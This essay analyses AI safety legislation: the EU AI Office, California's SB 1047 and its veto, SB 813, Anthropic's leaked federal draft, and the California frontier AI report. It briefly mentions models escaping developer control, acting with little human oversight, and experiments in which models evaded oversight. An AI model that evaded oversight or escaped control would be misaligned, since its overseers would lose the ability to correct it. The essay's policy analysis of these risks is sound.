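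The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their specific duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in information that developers leave out of their reports. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered developers a checklist for deciding who in the company oversees, manages, monitors and audits systemic risk.

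The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Legislators mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The rules for classifying models with systemic risk are unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026. The threshold was still 10²⁵ operations, although Carey had expected the Commission to adjust it often as training runs grew.

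## SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

The EU lets developers propose how much risk is acceptable and has officials check their reasoning. In August 2024, the month the EU's AI Act became law, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have left that judgment mainly to the courts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but later bills have returned to the idea behind it, a duty to take *reasonable care*. In negligence law, this means taking the precautions that a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances.

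### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the cost thresholds.

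SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Legislators did not define "mass casualties", and they excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

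A developer's duties began before training. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would order a full shutdown. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it.

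Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

The bill would also have required developers to publish their protocols, with sensitive parts removed, and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

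Legislators used the words "reasonable" and "unreasonable" instead of specifying a numerical probability of critical harm at which any of these duties would apply.

### From assurance to care

Early versions of the bill put a heavier burden of proof on developers. The April 2024 draft let a developer claim an exemption from some duties if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. That is much harder than showing that such a capability is unlikely. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill does not include it.

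The most important change to the bill came in August, when amendments gave developers a duty to take reasonable care. Earlier versions had required them to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that reasonable care was the ordinary standard of the common law, which judges develop case by case, and that nobody would have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm (*Guide to SB 1047*).

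The amendment replaced "reasonable assurance", a standard about the model, with "reasonable care", a standard about the company's conduct. An expert who believes that nobody really understands frontier models could argue that no developer can give assurance about one, and therefore that none should release one. But that expert would have to admit that a developer can be careful. The amendment therefore made it easier under the bill to release a model while experts still disagreed about its dangers.

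Legislators also narrowed what the state could do before anyone was hurt. In the final bill, the main financial penalty applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30%. The attorney general could also seek damages. A developer that skipped its safety tests would not have faced the main penalty if no such harm or imminent risk resulted. But the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, because the bill did not require harm or imminent risk for one.

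*Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes a letter attributed to Anthropic that asked for this kind of change. The letter called for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", on the grounds that catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and companies were still working out the best safety practices. In a post translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Dario Amodei later confirmed that he wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments.

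The letter's approach is attractive when experts disagree, because someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree that a company should pay for one it carelessly causes. Sceptics can accept such a rule as readily as they can accept a trigger.

Some amendments helped developers, but another moved the start of compulsory outside audits from 2028, the date the Assembly committee had proposed, to 2026.

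### How a court decides what was reasonable

The bill left the disputed judgment about risk to the courts. If the attorney general had sued, a judge or jury would have decided whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The bill listed four things for the court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so the court would have had to rely on the general law of negligence.

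Under that law, a company only has to guard against harm it could reasonably have foreseen. A harm can be foreseeable without being likely. After the International AI Safety Report and many public warnings, a frontier developer could hardly claim that a model helping to make a biological weapon was unforeseeable.

Courts also look at what other companies in the industry do. In the best-known case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost two barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In AI, industry custom means the habits of a handful of competing companies. If all of them test too little, a developer can't defend itself just by showing that the others do the same.

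Each side calls expert witnesses on technical questions, so the disagreement that legislators avoided would arise again in court. A judge can exclude opinions that are too speculative, and the jury then decides which witnesses to believe.

Hand gave the best-known account of how to weigh a precaution in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was away. Hand reasoned that a precaution is due if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the resulting loss (*L*):

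*B* < *P* × *L*

Judges don't usually give juries this formula, and many negligence cases involve no arithmetic. But the formula shows that reasonable care depends on the probability of harm, even when no one states it.

### Two experts in the witness box

Suppose a developer could have spent $20 million on extra safeguards that would have prevented a $10 billion accident. The precaution was due if the probability of the accident was above:

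$20 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.2%

One expert witness puts the probability at 0.01%, which makes the expected loss $1 million. On that estimate, the developer was right not to spend money on the safeguards. Another expert applies the same legal standard but puts the probability at 5%, which makes the expected loss $500 million. On that estimate, leaving out the safeguards was very careless.

The verdict may depend on how the jury understands the question. In a civil case, the attorney general must show that the developer was probably careless. Suppose the jurors think there is a 60% chance that the sceptical expert is right and a 40% chance that the worried one is. If they ask whether the true probability was above 0.2%, they will conclude that it probably wasn't, and the developer wins. But they could also ask whether a sensible company that did not know which expert to believe would have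 paid for the safeguards. To answer that, they should average the two estimates, weighted by those chances. The average is about 2%, which makes the expected loss about $200 million, and the developer loses the case.

The second question is closer to negligence law, which judges a company by how it behaved given what it could have known. A standard of reasonable care can therefore require caution even if the sceptics are probably right, though jurors may not reason this way.

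Jurors would also know that the accident had happened. A juror who had considered the two experts equally credible should then be about 99.8% sure that the worried one was closer to the truth, because that expert's estimate made an accident 500 times as likely. This inference about the experts is sound, but the legal question is what it was reasonable to believe before the accident, and jurors may struggle to separate the two. If the attorney general had instead sought an injunction before the accident, the court would have heard the same two experts without this reason to favour the worried one. The state might therefore have lost that case but won the later one, even though the developer's conduct was the same.

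### Can the threat of a lawsuit prevent a catastrophe?

Damages are awarded too late to prevent the catastrophe itself, but the prospect of paying them can lead companies to take precautions. The strength of that incentive depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. If a developer's leaders agree with the sceptical expert, they expect the $10 billion accident to cost them $1 million on average, even if they are certain to lose in court, so they will not spend $20 million to avoid it. The threat of liability therefore has the least effect on the developers who are most confident that their models are safe, and some of those may be the ones that most need to be careful.

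The threat is weaker still because a company cannot pay more than it has and the state may fail to prove its case. The table shows how these two problems affect a developer that cares only about its own money.

| The developer's position | Average payment if the accident happens | The safeguards save it money if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay for the whole loss and is sure to be liable | $10 billion | 0.2% |
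| It has only $1 billion and is sure to be liable | $1 billion | 2% |
| It has only $1 billion and a one-in-four chance of being liable | $250 million | 8% |

In the last case, even a developer that accepted the 5% estimate would save money by leaving out the safeguards. The biggest frontier developers could pay $10 billion, but not the trillions of dollars that a severe pandemic might cost, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

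SB 1047 would have closed off some of the ways developers could avoid paying for harm. A court could have made affiliated companies pay together if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, and developers could not have used contracts to pass their liability to customers. But the bill did not require developers to carry insurance. The United States requires nuclear power companies to carry it and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Compulsory insurance would also make insurers put a price on the risk, with their own money at stake. But insurers would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so they might disagree as widely as the experts do.

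Proving causation could also be difficult. If a terrorist made a pathogen with help from a chatbot, a textbook and a former colleague, the developer would argue that its model had added nothing important, or that the information was available elsewhere. The bill would have made this easier to investigate, because it would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model. The test records would have shown what the company knew about the model's abilities. If the attorney general acted on an imminent risk, they would not have had to show that the model had already hurt anyone.

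Jurors are not AI experts, but courts already ask people who aren't doctors or aircraft engineers to decide cases about surgery and plane crashes. In those cases, unlike in a case about an AI catastrophe, experts can usually point to thousands of earlier operations or flights. The bill would have given courts some help by having a state agency issue yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Many cases might also have depended on simpler questions, such as whether the company had run the tests it promised to run, which a jury can answer without deciding how likely a catastrophe was.

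Developers could fairly complain that under negligence law they would not know what was required of them until they had lost a case, but this is a weak argument against SB 1047 because they were already subject to negligence law. The bill left other legal duties in place and would have added a public official to enforce a duty of care and a written record for judging whether developers had met it.

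Even some critics of precautionary AI regulation favour this kind of law. Dean Ball, for example, drafted a federal statute that would "clarify and reinforce the common law as a means of AI governance" while preventing a "patchwork of precautionary AI regulations" (Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*).

### SB 813: an audit as evidence

California returned to the question of reasonable care with SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that Newsom signed in September 2026. Its supporters wanted private experts to help judge whether developers were being careful. The main difficulty was deciding how far a court should rely on those experts.

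In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version of the bill. Under that version, the attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had immunity from some lawsuits. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, describes a version with a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person could show otherwise.

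Both versions could have stopped a jury from hearing much of the argument about risk, because an auditor would already have settled it. They would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient auditor.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much more limited. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". These auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a suitable audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court decides how much weight to give it.

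The audits are also voluntary for developers, whereas SB 1047 would have required one every year (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A careful company may want an audit to show a jury later, but a careless one has a reason to avoid it, because the findings could help the opposing side in court.

The law may have more effect through the standards that the auditors use. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups could agree on what good testing looks like without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. If they do, courts will have a better standard for judging a developer than the habits of a few companies.

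### Anthropic's draft: going to court first

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft also relies on a court, but the main hearing would take place before a catastrophe instead of after one.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI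 models*). Independent evaluators would assess models every 180 days and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

The word "imminent" would probably prevent the government from using the worried expert's evidence to block the model. In the earlier example, that expert's 5% was 25 times the level at which a $20 million precaution was due, but a 5% chance of an accident at some unknown time is hardly an imminent catastrophe. The draft moves the decision to an earlier date but requires much stronger evidence. Anthropic itself had proposed a lower bar in June, when it said governments should be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

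According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would also decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available, which the Hand formula would weigh against the harm of blocking it.

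Hashim thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that was already before Congress, partly because the draft sets no standards for evaluators. The draft would also override some state safety laws and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. People could still sue for damages under state liability law after harm occurs.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the proposal to the government's emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that workplace accidents are limited in scale, whereas losing control of an AI system might be permanent.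 He added that even for workplaces, officials can get a temporary order before the employer has had a chance to respond. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court later.

The fear of abuse is plausible, since the government had taken two of Anthropic's own models off the market in June. But a quick hearing after the government blocks a model would also protect a company from abuse. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft keeps the model available while the experts are still arguing, and Mowshowitz's approach does not.

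In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei defended the use of courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models can become lax because nobody makes it follow a rigorous process, while one that has to explain itself to a court is often stricter. This is a good argument for letting courts review an agency's decisions, but a weaker defence of the draft, under which the agency would make no decision for the court to review. The judge would have to settle the technical dispute from scratch, perhaps within days, and with less expertise than the agency.

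Amodei also admitted the draft would have overridden too many state laws, and said he had not read it because Anthropic was not yet seriously trying to pass a bill. He promised the company would support mandatory testing and audits, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states. He wasn't sure Anthropic would write another bill.

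## The dispute over SB 1047 and Governor Newsom's veto

By the time SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom in September 2024, prominent AI scientists had taken opposite sides, so he could not follow expert advice without choosing among the experts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wanted him to sign the bill. Fortune (2024) listed three prominent opponents: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain; and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Kohler and Klaus (2024) write that the debate exposed "rifts among AI researchers".

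Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 only partly contradicted each other. Supporters argued that AI was dangerous and that the bill would cost little, while most opponents argued that the bill would cost a lot and said much less about the danger.

### How dangerous did each side think AI was?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made the supporters' case in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, addressed to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. The colleagues were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. The four admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, and thought some might emerge within years. They gave no probability. Whether a risk is "significant enough"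 also depends on what the precautions cost, so their claim about the danger relied partly on their claim that the bill would cost little.

They also predicted that rejecting the bill would look even more clearly like a mistake within a year, once more capable models came out. The evidence on biological weapons did become more worrying in 2025, but Anthropic and other developers added safeguards without SB 1047 to compel them, so a sceptic could still think the veto was right.

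Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a separate statement signed by current and former employees of leading AI companies. They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. One signatory was Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the bill's sponsors eventually counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters. These numbers show that the concern wasn't eccentric, but they don't measure how common it was, because nobody counted the people who chose not to sign.

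Li (2024) opposed the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* without arguing that a catastrophe was unlikely. Her complaint about the bill's aims was that it ignored other harms, such as bias and deepfakes. Ng came closer to disputing the risk. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), he warned Newsom against "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms", but did not explain why they were unlikely. He also wrote that AI's harmful uses were still poorly understood, which supports further research more than it supports confidence that the risk is low. LeCun, who expects gradual progress, more clearly doubts the danger itself.

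Politicians expressed the most detailed doubts. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had already written to the bill's author, Senator Wiener, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Lofgren thought the bill focused too much on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones like misinformation and discrimination. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties or weapons.

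"Hypothetical" can mean that a harm has not happened yet, or that nobody has good reason to expect it. Supporters of the bill accepted that no AI catastrophe had happened, but argued that there was good reason to expect one. An essay in The Nation (2024) notes that the bill directly addressed smaller disasters, such as a $500 million cyberattack, rather than existential risk. It adds that even companies opposing the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, said their most powerful models might soon pose risks of that kind.

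Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) used expert disagreement as an argument against the bill. They wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that AI safety researchers disagreed about scope and definitions, and that tests and standards were underdeveloped. They concluded that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. Bengio and three other professors started from much the same uncertainty but concluded that companies should have to take precautions. The two groups differed over who should bear the burden of proof, which uncertainty alone doesn't settle. Lofgren and Eshoo placed it on the bill's supporters, while the professors placed it on developers.

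### What would the bill cost, and would it work?

Li predicted that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. She also predicted that its compulsory "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, depriving universities of models they needed for teaching and research. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is often sceptical about AI progress, replied that developers would only have to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of severe harms, not predict every use.

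The kill-switch objection was mostly out of date when Li made it, because developers would only have had to shut down copies under their own control. Bengio (2024) made this point in a reply that Fortune also published. But he conceded that complying would not be a "trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. A developer that can't recall its model has a reason to hesitate to release it, and Li was right to count this as a drawback.

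Lofgren feared that companies would leave California or withhold models from it, as Meta had recently withheld one from Europe. Bengio and colleagues answered that the law would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that companies would hardly abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. Their reply addresses the concern about companies leaving but not the one about withheld models, since Meta had withheld its model without leaving Europe.

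The professors also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That is a good defence of liability, which costs a company little if it never causes harm. It is a weaker defence of compulsory audits and written safety protocols, because companies pay for those whether or not the danger is real.

Ng's main objection was that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and he thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Regulating applications is a reasonable way to deal with faulty medical devices or fake product reviews, where officials can find the people responsible. But someone using a model to build a weapon won't register that use, and the developer may be the only party that can prevent it.

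Lofgren and Eshoo questioned whether the bill would work. They argued that people in other states could still release modified open models and Californians could download them, so they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Someone who thought the danger was large could accept this argument, because it concerns how much of the danger the bill would remove. Their preference for controlling physical tools is also in tension with Ng's principle, since some laboratory equipment is general-purpose technology too.

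According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI argued that the bill was better suited to the federal government because it focused on national security risks, such as the spread of biological weapons. This objection was about who should act, and it suggests that OpenAI considered the risks real.

Anthropic's support depended on the bill's wording. It asked Wiener to limit lawsuits before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed new agency, and he made changes on both points, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. In late August, Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was unusual in weighing the two against each other, but it had also helped to weaken the bill and would have to obey it.

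### Borrowed authority

Politicians relied more on the scientists' reputations than on their arguments. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Fortune (2024) reported that she and other members of Congress sided with Li. Lovely reports in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Pelosi described Li as widely seen as California's top AI academic. But Li's article barely discussed the concerns behind the bill, so Pelosi could not have learned from it whether they were hypothetical.

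Supporters did the same. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told KQED that "really eminent scientists" were worried, and the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) cited experts' calls for action as a reason to prevent future harms. Neither argument helps a reader who knows that other eminent scientists opposed the bill.

Readers also needed to know about the experts' interests. Li had founded an AI company, World Labs, that had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) later reported, but the biographical note beside her article described her only as a computer scientist. TIME disclosed that Ng ran an AI investment fund. Bengio's article carried a note that Wiener's office had helped arrange it. None of this shows that anyone was insincere, but it makes counting eminent names even less useful.

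### What the committees told legislators

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from April, gave legislators a more one-sided account. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had complained that the bill forced developers to speculate about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Committee staff replied that the complaint contradicted public warnings by industry leaders and leading academics. They quoted Hinton and Bengio in support of the bill and cited a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

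This was a good answer to an industry group, which can't easily dismiss a danger that the industry's own leaders warn about. But the staff did not present any scientist's sceptical view alongside those of Hinton and Bengio, and they quoted Li only on universities' lack of computing power. The 2023 statement also gives no probability of extinction, so someone who thought it very unlikely could have signed. In the staff's defence, Li and Ng did not publish their articles until August.

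The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a warning from AI company employees about human extinction. Staff called the bill's main requirements the "bare minimum" and quoted only trade associations under arguments in opposition. Staff of both committees wrote that the future was unclear but the need to respond now was "evident", and they quoted a think tank's warning that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. They adopted this precautionary rule without presenting a scientific case against it.

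The Assembly staff were more candid about which models were dangerous. They thought it unlikely that the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm, and they accepted that models at the bill's compute threshold might be completely harmless. Their solution was the adjustable threshold, which the state could keep raising if the sceptics were right, so that the law would cover fewer and fewer models.

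### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe consequences for bad actors, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. These views alone would be reasons to sign the bill, because it provided for protocols, safeguards and penalties.

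But Newsom also insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", and objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had used in her letter to Wiener. He didn't say how likely a catastrophe was or mention that experts disagreed about it.

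This amounts to requiring evidence before a government acts, but the government wouldn't have to wait for people to get hurt. It could act on a trajectory analysis, which would measure what successive models can do and estimate when they will become dangerous.

An invented example shows what such an analysis could settle. Suppose models' scores on a test of biological skill double every six months, and a law takes two years to draft, pass and enforce. Two experts accept these figures but disagree about the score at which a model becomes dangerous. If it takes *k* times today's score, the time left before legislators must start is:

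6 × log₂(*k*) − 24 months

| Dangerous score, compared with today's | Time until models reach it | Time left before legislators must start |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 24 months | None |
| 1,024 times | 60 months | 36 months |

The experts agree about the trajectory, but one wants a law now and the other would wait three years. A third might think that no score on a written test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon. The analysis is still useful because it narrows a vague argument about catastrophe to one about what counts as dangerous. But to act on it, a government has to choose the level at which a model counts as dangerous, and Newsom did not propose one. His condition therefore did not oblige him to sign a later bill, whatever the analysis found.

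Wiener had already offered a rough trajectory analysis in April, which the Senate Judiciary Committee printed. He noted that AI models' average performance improved predictably with training computation. The largest existing models had used about 10²⁵ operations, and tests of them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He therefore thought it prudent to test models trained with more than 10²⁶. Newsom did not explain why this analysis was insufficient. He could have replied that average performance is a poor guide to a particular skill, such as making a pathogen. Wiener had acknowledged that individual skills were harder to predict.

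### A veto or a broader bill?

Newsom's objections to the bill point to different remedies.

| Newsom's objection | Remedy it suggests | What SB 1047 already provided |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous | Cover more models | The state could lower the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold |
| Large models face strict standards even for basic uses | Cover fewer uses | Nothing, since the duties applied whatever the use |
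| Rules must keep pace with the technology | Make the rules easier to change | Adjustable compute thresholds and yearly guidance |
| There was no trajectory analysis | Gather evidence before setting limits | Compulsory tests and incident reports, which would have supplied some of the evidence |

Newsom's objection about smaller models is an argument for a broader bill. A law that misses some dangerous models can still reduce the danger from the ones it covers. It would be worse than no law only if it cost too much or made people complacent. Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" but gave no evidence that the bill would create one. An early version of the bill also covered models that performed similarly to the largest ones. Industry groups complained that this definition was uncertain, Senate staff found it unclear, and it was removed by June.

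The objection about basic uses is stronger as a complaint about cost. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the safeguards seemed like overkill for an AI designed to write poetry. But a general-purpose model that writes poetry could also help with a cyberattack, and its developer can't know in advance which one a customer will want.

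Wiener complained that Newsom had found the bill both too weak and too strong. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that Newsom could have raised these points while the bill could still be amended. He also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI minds had helped write it. This is another appeal to authority, since experts can help write a bill without having measured the danger.

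Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote in the veto message. Newsom had recently worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and Mowshowitz did not believe that a bill covering small developers would have had a better chance. He suspected that the real reasons were lobbying, fear for the industry or presidential ambition, though the message is not enough to tell whether he was right. Mowshowitz also objected to the substance of the message, arguing that rules about particular uses would burden ordinary businesses without stopping a dangerous model from reaching people who ignore the rules. Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's explanation as sincere, also feared that such rules would bury businesses in paperwork.

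Newsom's veto was more defensible than his critics allowed. He could consistently complain that the bill was both too broad and too narrow, because a poor measure of danger can be both, as industry groups had argued in April. Four months after the veto, DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 gave some support to his view that cost was a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Delay also looked fairly safe, since Assembly staff thought existing models were unlikely to cause a critical harm, and the bill's supporters said it covered models that did not yet publicly exist. If a year's work would produce a better law, the main downside of waiting was the risk during that year.

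This defence works only if the year produces a law. Newsom did sign a narrower frontier AI law in 2025, so a writer in the Los Angeles Times (2024) had been too pessimistic in fearing that a veto would signal no regulation until a catastrophe happened. But Newsom had set no deadline for a law. His veto also blocked testing and reporting duties that could have improved the evidence in the meantime, although Lofgren and Eshoo had praised the bill's public reporting requirements. He turned to a group of experts, whose leaders included Li, for the evidence he wanted.

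## The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three people to help California decide what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, among the bill's most prominent opponents; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. They took no position on how likely a catastrophe is. They argued that a government can have good evidence of a danger before anyone gets hurt, and they recommended policies that would produce more of that evidence.

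### The authors and the draft

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models planned to review research on frontier models, publish a draft and revise it after public comment, according to its *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani, who later urged AI scientists to seek a consensus, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June.

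The draft's reviewers held a wide range of views, although Li's role could suggest that Newsom wanted a group that would confirm his veto. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had urged Newsom to sign the bill, as well as Arvind Narayanan. The group was less careful about financial interests. The title page gives only Stanford as the affiliation of Li and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, although both had co-founded AI companies.

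The final version mainly added new evidence of risk. In the three months since the draft, Anthropic had released a model with extra safeguards against weapons misuse, and OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The final version also covered in more detail the models that companies use internally and whistleblowers who are not employees. It acknowledged that compulsory disclosure might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, and it warned more strongly against relying on compute thresholds alone.

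### A trajectory without a forecast

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) described the group's work as providing the trajectory analysis that the governor had found missing from SB 1047. The report included some recent evidence about that trajectory. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation, and Google thought that a version of Gemini only months away might greatly assist serious cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues also cited experiments in which models had evaded oversight, behavior they considered harmless for now but a possible sign of future trouble.

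The California Report on Frontier AI Policy notes that experts disagree about whether AI progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with some evidence for each view. It does not project the trajectory of progress into the future, propose a level at which a model becomes dangerous, or estimate how long California could safely wait before acting.

Much of the new evidence also came from the companies' own tests, which outsiders often could not check. This weakness is one of the best arguments for the report's recommendations.

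### Evidence before harm

Most importantly, the report broadened what counts as evidence. In medicine, evidence-based policy often relies on randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI was too immature for such a strict standard, so they also accepted historical comparisons, computer models, simulations and tests in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They pointed out that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

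The nuclear example shows that evidence can come before harm, but it makes predictions about AI seem more reliable than they are. Physicists understood nuclear fission so well that the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a frontier model will do. The results of a simulated biological attack depend on assumptions about the attacker's skill, how much the model helps and how difficult the laboratory work is, and experts dispute these assumptions.

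The broader definition still undermines a common argument against regulation. Under it, an opponent of a bill could not conclude that there was no evidence of catastrophic risk just because no AI catastrophe had happened. They would have to explain what was wrong with the tests and simulations. But the report does not say how strong such evidence must be, or what to do when two simulations disagree.

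### Three warnings that proved right

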